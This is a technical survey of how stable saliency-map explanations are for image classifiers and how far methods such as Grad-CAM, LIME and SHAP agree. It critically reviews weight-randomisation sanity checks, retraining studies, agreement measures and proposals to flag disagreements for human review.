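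The grid only partly explains why Grad-CAM's maps stay stable. A map that stayed the same because it didn't depend on the classifier would fail COSE and SenC, but Grad-CAM had the best overall COSE average and did well in the SenC test on ImageNet. Its maps seem to follow changes in the classifier's behaviour, at least when the relevant parts of the image are large compared with the grid cells.

A fairer version of FASS would rotate the maps back and average every method's map over the same 7 by 7 grid before scoring it. If Integrated Gradients then scored close to Grad-CAM, the difference between them would come mostly from resolution, and blurring would give the same stability.

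## Changes to the network or to the class explained

The comparisons so far kept the network fixed and changed only the random draws or the image. Researchers also change the network or the class explained. If they replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, or explain the class "tennis ball" instead of "dog", the map should change. If they train a second, equally good network, most users hope the map will stay roughly the same. These results should be read together, because a correlation of 0.9 between the maps of two trained networks means little if an untrained network gives nearly the same map.

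### The randomisation test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Move down one layer at a time, keeping the earlier replacements, until the whole network is random.
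4. Compare each new map with the original.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact. In a separate experiment, it shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has not learned what a zero looks like, so its saliency map for an image of a zero should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

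The networks were Inception v3, randomised in 17 stages, and smaller ones for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |
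| Integrated Gradients | Outline of the object remains, signs change | Outline remains, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, also failed with random weights. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

Adebayo and colleagues use a tiny network to show how edges can appear without any learning. The network slides one three-by-three filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at each pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Along an edge, some are active and others are not, so the edge stands out even if the filter's weights are random.

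Integrated Gradients keeps the outline for a different reason. With a black baseline, black pixels always get an attribution of zero, so the shape of a digit on a black background stays visible whatever the weights are. On Inception v3, the rank correlation with the original map stayed fairly high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. Someone who sees only the brightness of the map could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

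Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. By SSIM, which scores similarity window by window, its maps on Inception v3 changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation, yet Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing. The SSIM formula may explain the discrepancy, because it gives a perfect score of 1 to any window in which both maps are blank, and Grad-CAM's ReLU can leave large areas blank.

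Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or KernelSHAP. Both methods work from the classifier's scores, so randomizing the weights should change their coefficients. But a display that always outlines the top five superpixels would still show five neat patches for a network with random weights.

### Noise and leftover structure

The randomisation test would catch a method that always marks the same disc in the centre, but not one that draws random dots. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that uncorrelated maps get close to the lowest possible SSIM, which counts as the best result in this test. Plain gradients in deep networks look much like noise, so part of their good score may come from speckle that would change anyway, which the test cannot distinguish from a real response to the weights.

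Their other objection is that randomising only the top layers should leave some of the map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. In maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, the lake and the grass remained unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers still stood out.

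Strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into the next layer, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as in the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore hardly change, but the test would give a better result to a less faithful method whose map changes a lot. The choice of layer can also matter a great deal. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to a network that turns images into lists of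 numbers instead of class scores. Randomising any one of the first three layers listed reduced the correlation with the original map to about 0.1, but randomising only the fourth left it at 0.92.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a test that changes the image. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches in each map with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how fast the predicted probability fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test. However, blurring changes a detailed patch more than a smooth one, which favours any method that marks edges, so an edge detector would have been a useful control.

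The objections are a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to see whether randomisation has an effect. The objections are less effective as a defence of Guided Backpropagation, because its map still looks the same when every layer of Inception v3 is random and no learned lower layers remain to explain the similarity.

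### Pictures with only one thing to mark

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image is a digit on a black background, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to it. Similar maps from the two networks are therefore weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs with one large object in the middle have much the same problem.

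They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to use a different part of the image from the one an untrained network responds to.

| Images | What the network has to recognise | What should stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole digits and digits without a bottom half | Whether half is missing | The part of the image that shows whether the digit is complete |
| Digits, some with a rectangle or circle added | The added shape, or the digit, depending on the network | The shape for one network, the digit for the other |
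| Two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon | The object from a fixed list of five, here the espresso | The espresso only |

On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps clearly differed between trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, a trained ResNet18's map marked only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and a network not trained on this task marked both objects.

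Yona and Greenfeld show this effect with example maps but report no similarity scores, so it is hard to know how reliable it is. Even so, a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network entirely. They do not make its maps more useful for ordinary photographs, where maps from the trained and random networks can still look too alike for a user to tell apart. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass their version of it.

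### Attempts to repair the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). To reduce speckle, Smooth MPRT averages the saliency maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that learned early features don't survive until the end of the test.

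As Binder and colleagues would predict, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did worse after this averaging, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the speckle that this averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

The other replacement, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into bins and calculates the entropy *ξ* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of values in bin *i*. The score is the relative increase after all layers become random:

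(*ξ*(random) − *ξ*(trained)) / *ξ*(trained)

Suppose that 70% of a trained network's map values fall in one bin and 10% in each of three others. The entropy is 0.94 with natural logarithms. If the random network's values spread evenly over the four bins, the entropy is 1.39 and the score is 0.47. The reasoning is that a random network has no clear evidence for any class, so a faithful map should become less orderly.

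This prevents noise that was already in the map from raising the score, but it also ignores where the values are. If randomisation moved a bright patch from the dog to the lawn without changing its size or brightness, the score would be zero. Conversely, a map could get a high score while its brightest area stayed in place. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of images and network. None was consistently best, and no method's map became as disorderly as a random one. The revised test is better suited to finding problems than to choosing a method.

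### Two classes on the same photograph

Changing the class is a less drastic test than randomising the weights, because it leaves the trained network intact. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, explained the top two predictions for each of up to 1,000 correctly classified images. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated the percentage that the two maps had in common. Two random selections would share 5% on average, and two identical maps would share 100%. They then used a Wilcoxon test, which compares ranked differences, to test whether the median share was below 50%.

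They applied this to Grad-CAM and several related methods that combine a layer's feature maps in other ways. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the plain average of its slopes. Grad-CAM++ also gives each map a single weight, but it uses only positive slopes and counts some positions more than others. LayerCAM multiplies every cell by its own positive slope. If a feature map has two cells with a value of 3 and slopes of 1 and 0, Grad-CAM gives each cell 1.5, Grad-CAM++ also gives the two cells equal values, and LayerCAM gives them 3 and 0.

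The table shows where the test found a median overlap below half on networks trained on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LayerCAM | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

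Williamson and colleagues describe many of the maps as nearly identical, and their examples do look that way. But their test supports a weaker claim, because the p-value of 1 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 shows that the overlap was usually above half, but not by how much.

High overlap is also less worrying for the top two classes than for two arbitrary ones. If the network's top class for a photograph is one breed of terrier, the second may well be another, and the evidence for both is on the same dog. Pictures with two unrelated objects, such as the espresso and the baboon, would test this better, because a map that marks both objects for either class is clearly wrong.

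DenseNet-201 looks better than the other networks only at its last convolution. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse, selective features, because fewer than 20 of that layer's feature maps were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in other networks. But in a standard DenseNet-201 that layer produces only 32 feature maps, while the classifier receives 1,920, most of them from earlier layers. A Grad-CAM map of the last convolution therefore leaves out most of what the classifier uses. At the final normalisation layer, which includes all 1,920, Grad-CAM failed as it did elsewhere.

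Their own method, CASE, removes the evidence that a class shares with its competitors. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients, *ḡ*. It then subtracts the part of the target's gradient *g* that points in the same direction:

*g*′ = *g* − (*g* · *ḡ* / ‖*ḡ*‖²) *ḡ*

Suppose one feature represents fur and another represents floppy ears. If the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the competitors' average gradient is (2, 0), the formula gives (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). Fur disappears from the explanation because the competing breeds have it too, leaving only the ears.

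CASE passed on every network, partly because it is designed to subtract what the classes have in common. Hiding the 5% of pixels it ranked highest reduced the network's confidence by 0.141 on ResNet-50 and 0.132 on VGG-19, about as much as with Grad-CAM (0.136 and 0.133). The two methods may simply explain different things. Fur that two breeds share belongs in an explanation of what raised one breed's score, but not in an explanation of why the network chose that breed over the other.

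### Training again

Results for retrained networks depend on whether the architecture stays the same. In a study of chest X-rays, Arun and colleagues (2021) called the similarity of maps from separately trained networks "repeatability" when the architecture was the same and "reproducibility" when it differed. Elangovan and Ting (2026), summarising the results in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, report that XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients values over regions of the image, was the most repeatable method on InceptionV3 but performed differently on DenseNet-121. Reproducibility was low throughout. A hospital that replaced one architecture with another could therefore see different areas highlighted on the same X-ray.

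Re Depaolini and Hasson found a similar pattern in 2026 with more architectures. Their networks predict authenticity ratings for a set of 1,367 AI-generated images, so the maps show what raises or lowers a rating instead of a class score. The ten versions of each architecture had different random starting weights and different splits of the images into training, validation and test sets.

The table gives the average similarity between two versions of the same architecture. Barlow Twins is a ResNet50 that learned its features without labels.

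| Architecture | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM IoU, top 5% | LIME correlation | LIME IoU, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

The IoU shows differences that are not visible in the correlation. At an IoU of 0.77, two regions of equal size share about 87% of their area, but at 0.41 they share only 58%. For LIME, the figures may also include variation from its random sampling. On average, its linear model explained only 44% to 60% of the variance in the networks' predictions, so the coefficients are a rough summary in any case.

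These figures probably overstate how similar fully retrained networks would be. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept all the convolutional layers frozen and trained only a small network on top, because they had too few images to retrain the rest. All ten Grad-CAM maps therefore combine the same feature maps and differ only in the weights. Giving the small network random weights would be a useful control. If the resulting maps also correlated strongly with the originals, the similarity would come mostly from the frozen layers.

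DenseNet161's low Grad-CAM score may result from the choice of layer. Grad-CAM was applied to the last convolution, as in the CASE experiments. In this architecture, that layer normally produces 48 feature maps, while the small network on top receives 2,208. Retraining can shift importance between these 48 and the rest without much effect on the prediction. With LIME, which doesn't depend on a choice of layer, DenseNet161 scored about the same as most of the other architectures. EfficientNetB3 scored low with both methods, so its explanations probably do vary more.

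The maps agreed much less across architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson describe the correlations between the architectures' average maps as moderate for Grad-CAM and relatively low for LIME. For a third method, which hides squares of three sizes around every pixel, the correlations were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. Noise from retraining is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because averaging removes random variation and should make the maps more alike. Some individual images still had very similar maps across architectures.

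Part of the disagreement between the maps reflects real differences between the networks. People tend to rate sharp, technically good images as more authentic, and the correlation between quality and authenticity ratings was 0.84. With the effect of quality removed, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other networks. The VGG networks had apparently learned to predict quality, and their Grad-CAM maps differed most from the rest.

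That explanation doesn't cover the other four architectures, which also agreed only moderately. Images with more consistent Grad-CAM maps did not have significantly smaller prediction errors, so consistency was not a sign of accuracy. The disagreement isn't a problem for someone debugging one network, because the map only has to describe that network. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from the map what makes an image look authentic, or where a disease shows on an X-ray, because the answer depends on which architecture they trained.

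### Before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting compared two stages of training instead of separately trained networks. They trained three architectures to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. The convolutional layers kept their ImageNet weights for the first ten rounds of training, and some of those layers could change in the next ten. Elangovan and Ting compared the maps from round 8 and round 19 on the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly in both rounds.

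They scaled each map from 0 to 1, marked everything above 0.2, and calculated the IoU of the two marked regions. They also calculated the correlation between the full maps.

| Architecture | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

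InceptionV3 has the most stable maps by IoU under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method. This one reversal is enough to support their conclusion because it shows that stability doesn't depend on the network alone. It is more striking because the two methods are closely related and use the same feature maps and gradients.

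The experiment is much weaker evidence about how common such reversals are or which architecture to choose. Only the top two architectures change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last under both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the reversal complete. They report one training run per architecture, so another random seed might change the gap of 0.047 under Grad-CAM++. The averages also give tuberculosis a weight of 0.528 to offset its rarity, so at most about 140 images determine more than half of each average.

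The choice of measure matters even more than the choice of method. ResNet50V2 has the most stable maps by correlation under both methods, but the least stable by IoU. InceptionV3 has the highest IoU under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation.

The threshold probably explains much of this. Marking everything above 0.2 lets the size of the region vary, and a diffuse map can cover most of the image. Two random regions that each cover 87% of an image would have an IoU of about 0.77, nearly the same as InceptionV3's. Overlap also falls when a map becomes more concentrated, even if its peak stays in place. If the marked region shrinks to half its size without moving, the IoU falls to 0.5. Elangovan and Ting found that, under both methods, the architecture whose maps changed least in spread had the highest IoU and the one whose maps changed most had the lowest. Marking a fixed share of each map,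 as Re Depaolini and Hasson did, would show whether the reversal persists.

The network also changed between the two rounds. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, rose from about 0.97 to at least 0.99. Restricting the comparison to correctly classified images keeps the label the same, but the network's output may depend on better evidence in the second round. If a map moved from the edge of the X-ray to the diseased part of the lung, the stability score would fall even though both the network and its explanation had improved.

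## Agreement between methods on the same prediction

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP usually produce three different maps for the same prediction. Since the image, network and class are the same, the differences must come from the methods, their settings or the way the researcher compares the maps. The comparison alone can make two matching maps look unrelated.

### Scoring agreement

Researchers mostly measure agreement by the IoU of the marked regions, the rank correlation over all pixels, or the number of top regions that two maps share. Resolution affects all three. Suppose one method divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid and gives every pixel in a cell the same value. Another method assigns each cell the same importance as the first does, but puts it all on a random tenth of the cell's pixels. If each map marks its top 4,096 pixels, the area of four cells, the IoU is 0.05, while two random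 regions of that size would score 0.04. The rank correlation is about 0.02. Averaging the second map over the cells would raise both scores to 1.

Smooth maps can have the opposite problem, because two smooth maps with a bright middle will look alike whatever they explain. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that Grad-CAM's maps may correlate well partly because each value from the small grid covers a large area of the image. A useful control would be to compare one photograph's Grad-CAM map with another photograph's LIME map.

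IoU also drops when the marked regions differ in size, as in the fine-tuning study. Marking the same share of pixels in every map prevents this, but if a map has only one small bright spot, the marked region will include pixels that hardly matter.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) defines six measures of agreement between methods that rank regions. LIME's top three regions might be, in order, the head (positive), the body (positive) and the grass (negative), while SHAP's might be the head (positive), the grass (negative) and the body (negative).

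| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Regions on both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Regions on both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Regions in the same position on both lists | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Regions with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of regions in the same order | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation of the two orders | 0.5 |

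A paper could truthfully report perfect agreement or 33% agreement for these two lists.

### Early comparisons

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan compared LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE on 56 mammograms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (2022). RISE applies many random masks to an image and adds them up, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. For each mammogram, the researchers counted the pixels in LIME's top six superpixels and took the same number of top pixels from the other two maps. They also calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of pixel pairs that two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

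| Methods | Top pixels in common | Kendall's tau, all pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28.3% | 0.004 |
| LIME and SHAP | 24.7% | 0.154 |
| RISE and SHAP | 22.5% | 0.003 |
| All three | 9.5% | – |

It is hard to tell whether these percentages are low without knowing how much of the image six superpixels cover. Two random lists share, on average, a percentage equal to their coverage, so 25% would be far above chance if each list covered 3% of the image but no better than chance if each covered a quarter. When Rafferty and colleagues tried lists of three to seven superpixels on other images, the overlap between each pair of methods kept rising as the lists got longer.

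All three methods did badly on the same mammograms, usually ones with irregular breast shapes, where they marked the background as important. Rafferty and colleagues blame the methods, because the classifier was 96% accurate. But an accurate classifier can still rely on the background, and the fact that all three methods agreed is a reason to check whether this one does. Covering the background and running the classifier again would test this more directly than adding a fourth explanation method.

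Krishna and colleagues found much higher agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC. The average rank correlation was 0.90 and the feature agreement was 0.95. Among gradient methods, however, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs also disagreed strongly.

Most of this contrast probably comes from the units being ranked. The gradient methods ranked every pixel, while LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels taken from the dataset's own outlines of objects, and a typical photograph has only a few of these. If every photograph had just two regions, each rank correlation would be either 1 or −1, so an average of 0.90 would mean that the two methods gave the same order for 95% of the photographs.

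Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also measure different things. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and that Integrated Gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods in different pairs agreed poorly, probably because only the second pair multiplies gradients by input values.

### Comparisons since 2025

*Evaluation of Similarity of Image Explanations Produced by SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM* (Yavtukhovskyi and Tretynyk, 2025) compared the three methods on mammograms with a ResNet-18 and on ImageNet photographs with a VGG-16. The maps overlapped by less than half on average, and the methods were "most often independent". If "half" refers to an IoU of 0.5, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because two equal regions with that IoU share two-thirds of their area. Agreement also differed considerably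 between the two experiments, but each dataset had its own network, so the difference could come from the data or the network.

Agreement was higher in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, November 2026), which explained the predictions of six networks that vote on the species of parasite in a blood sample. The study used 2,847 small crops from 250 microscope images and marked the highest-valued quarter of each map. The third column below converts the IoU into the approximate share of each marked region that the other region covers.

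| Methods | Mean IoU | Shared area | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.63 | 77% | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.57 | 73% | 0.51 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.54 | 70% | 0.48 |

The methods clearly agree more than two random quarters of an image, which have an IoU of 0.14, but chance is a weak baseline for tight crops around a parasite. A map that always favours the centre had an IoU of 0.41 with the annotated boxes, so any methods that mark the middle of the crop will overlap substantially.

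LIME and SHAP were the least similar pair in the study by Bitew and colleagues, but they were the most similar pair by Kendall's tau in the mammogram study and agreed closely on the PASCAL VOC photographs. The results probably differ because the earlier studies used KernelSHAP on superpixels, while Bitew and colleagues used the pixel-level DeepSHAP.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) examined where in the image the maps differ, which these averages don't show. They used three convolutional networks trained to recognise malaria in images of single blood cells. They compared Integrated Gradients with GradientSHAP, and Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the class score that results when the map masks the image. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one map in each pair from the other, and marked every pixel whose absolute difference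 was more than one standard deviation above the average.

The marked pixels for the two pixel-level methods looked like scattered noise. The two coarse methods differed in connected areas. On EfficientNet-B0, these areas were near the outer edge of the parasite, and the methods agreed about the centre. On ResNet-18, the differences were mainly inside the parasite.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest that the pattern on ResNet-18 reflects a stronger reliance on structures inside the parasite. The evidence for this is weak, because two smooth blobs with the same centre but different widths also produce a ring of disagreement, even with no difference in what the network uses. Their threshold also adapts to each pair of maps, so even two nearly identical maps would usually have some pixels marked. The pictures therefore show where two maps differ most, but not whether the difference is large.

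### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared whether methods differed in their top features (21 people), the signs they gave features (19), the order of the top features (18) and the order of particular features of interest (16). All but one said that the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

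In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from the interviews, each saw five pairs of conflicting explanations. The network being explained uses seven tabular features to predict whether a criminal defendant counts as high-risk. Participants who thought the explanations in a pair disagreed could choose one or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7.0%.

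Their reasons had little to do with the network. About a third cited the method's theory or how recent it was, another third said that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the network.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of participants, or 12 of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their work and described what they did, used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them. Seven relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, five had no clear answer, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and the choice between explanations involved no images, so the percentages may not apply to people who work with heatmaps. The study is still good evidence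 that experienced users lack a standard way to settle a disagreement.

### Is disagreement a fault?

Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the reported disagreement between methods is to be expected. Methods can differ in their baseline, the path they take from the baseline to the image, how they choose altered copies, and their value function. The value function is the score a method assigns when only some regions are present, so it depends on what replaces the missing regions. Two methods that differ in any of these choices calculate different quantities, so a difference between their maps is weak evidence about the network.

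Two methods can even rank the same regions in different orders and both be correct. Suppose a dog's score rises by 0.6 if one or both ears are visible, and by 0.1 if the tail is visible. Hiding one region at a time gives each ear 0 and the tail 0.1, so the tail ranks first. Shapley values give each ear 0.3 and the tail 0.1, so the tail ranks last.

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol with four steps:

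1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as pixels or superpixels.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger budget.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks don't explain it.

### The protocol applied to LIME and SHAP

The LIME and SHAP maps in the study by Bitew and colleagues, with their IoU of 0.54, are a good test case.

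| Check | LIME | SHAP (DeepSHAP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Quickshift superpixels | Pixels | Different |
| Missing content | Mean colour, if left at the default | 100 training crops as references | Probably different |
| Sampling error | 100 altered copies | One set of 100 references | Not measured |

The comparison fails at the first step, so the value of 0.54 is not evidence that either method is wrong. Anyone repeating the comparison would also need to check that both methods explain the same output, because LIME usually explains a probability, while users often apply DeepSHAP to the raw score.

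A fairer comparison would replace DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP and give both methods the same superpixels, fill and class score. It would then run each method several times with different seeds. If two methods estimate the same map with independent errors, their maps have an average correlation of about √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations between each method's own reruns. In the study of scanned documents, LIME with quickshift had a rerun correlation of 0.432, so its correlation with even a noise-free version of the same map would be only about 0.66.

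The malaria study may have had similar noise, since it used a tenth of LIME's default number of copies. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the disagreement. Increasing the number of copies until the reruns agree would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise.

However, the protocol does not compare how the methods weight the altered copies. LIME and KernelSHAP weight them differently, which changes the coefficients even in the three-region example, where sampling plays no part. A pair of methods could therefore pass the first three steps and still calculate different quantities. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of altered copies in their general principle but not in the protocol. Adding these weights to the second step would solve this.

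### The user's question

The opposing view is that these distinctions don't matter to the people who look at the maps. Software typically presents a heatmap as showing which parts of the image the classifier used. A doctor who sees one map highlight a lesion and another highlight a label in the corner of the scan therefore has two conflicting answers, whatever baselines the methods used. One data scientist, who already knew that the methods' values were not comparable, told Krishna and colleagues that explanations should at least give "consistent insights", meaning the same top features in roughly the same order.

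Both sides are partly right because they are describing different faults. Two methods with different baselines can both be correct, but a display that hides the baseline is misleading. A caption such as "regions whose replacement with grey lowers the score" would remove some of the apparent conflict, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether the corner label affects the prediction. Finding out requires covering the label in a realistic way and checking whether the prediction changes.

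*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a network's training, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could make explanations easier to use, but it produces a different network, so it can't resolve disagreements about a network already in use. The training also rewards agreement whether or not the shared explanation is faithful.

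Other evaluations choose one trusted method and score the rest by how closely they agree with it. The catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes this approach and names Shapley values as a common reference. A low score then shows only that a method differs from SHAP. In the example of the ears and the tail, a correct ranking would get a low score.

### Averaging the maps

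A participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues proposed combining explanations when they conflict. Averaging explanations from different methods is harder to justify than averaging several runs of the same method, where random errors partly cancel out. If one map marks only the lesion and another only the corner label, the average marks both at half strength, which neither method supports. Averaging also does not remove an error that the methods share, such as one caused by a grey fill that looks like the background.

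The maps also need a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the result. If each map is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a gradient map with one extremely bright pixel will be nearly black everywhere else and contribute almost nothing to the average. A smooth Grad-CAM map will then dominate the average, even if it is less faithful.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi avoid averaging for a related reason, since one strong map can produce a high average by itself. They mark only the pixels that are high in both maps. This shows better what the methods have in common, but it can leave very few pixels. In the mammogram study, the three methods shared an average of 9.5% of their top pixels, and on at least one image they shared none, though the classifier may still have used parts of that image.

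### Flagging cases for human review

Disagreement might still be useful as a warning. Bitew and colleagues propose sending a prediction to a human expert when the explanation methods don't support it. They found that predictions with more support were more often correct.

| Supporting methods | Crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | 73.8% |
| 1 | 612 | 81.0% |
| 2 | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 712 | 89.5% |

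But "support" here means that a method's marked region has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box around the parasite. It doesn't measure whether the methods agree with each other. Two regions the size of the box can both meet this threshold even if the IoU between them is only 0.2. Three methods that mark the same staining fault agree perfectly but count as no support. The result therefore suggests that predictions are more reliable when the maps fall on the parasite, but it doesn't show that they are more reliable when the methods agree. A new blood sample also has no annotated box, so a clinic would have to use the box from its own detection software, which may be wrong in exactly the cases that need review.

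The number of supporting methods is a weak filter for finding errors. Reviewing every crop with fewer than two supporting methods would find about 40% of the errors by checking 30% of the crops, while checking the same number at random would find 30%. The number of supporting methods also adds little to the networks' own confidence. A correct prediction had higher confidence than an incorrect one 81.2% of the time, and adding the number of supporting methods raised this to 83.6%.

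Some of the figures are also puzzling. The table covers all 2,847 crops, including 1,708 used to train the networks. Bitew and colleagues repeated the analysis on 683 held-out crops and got the same gap of 7.3 percentage points between supported and unsupported predictions. Each species' gap and confidence interval were also identical in both analyses, which is very unlikely for samples of such different sizes. Also, 412 crops contain no parasite to put a box around, yet only 251 crops have no supporting method.

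To find out whether low agreement is a useful warning, researchers would have to test how well the overlap between the maps predicts errors on new images, and compare it with how well the network's confidence predicts them. It may not be useful, since greater agreement across architectures did not go with smaller errors in the study of image authenticity. Flagging low agreement would also miss errors in which every method correctly marks the parasite but the network names the wrong species.

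## Scores computed from the map, and tests of those scores

When maps disagree, many researchers choose between them using scores that software can compute without human judges. Quantus, an open-source library, offers many of these scores. Some use only the map, some measure how the classifier's output changes when the image changes, and others need a box around the object. The scores often rank the same methods in different orders, so researchers have started to test the scores themselves.

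### Simplicity

Entropy and the Gini index both measure how unevenly a map distributes importance. They use each cell's share *p*, which is its absolute value divided by the sum of all the cells' absolute values, so the shares add up to 1.

- entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where lower means simpler
- Gini index = ΣΣ |*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*| / (2*n*), summed over all ordered pairs of the *n* cells, where higher means simpler

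| Map | Shares of the four cells | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
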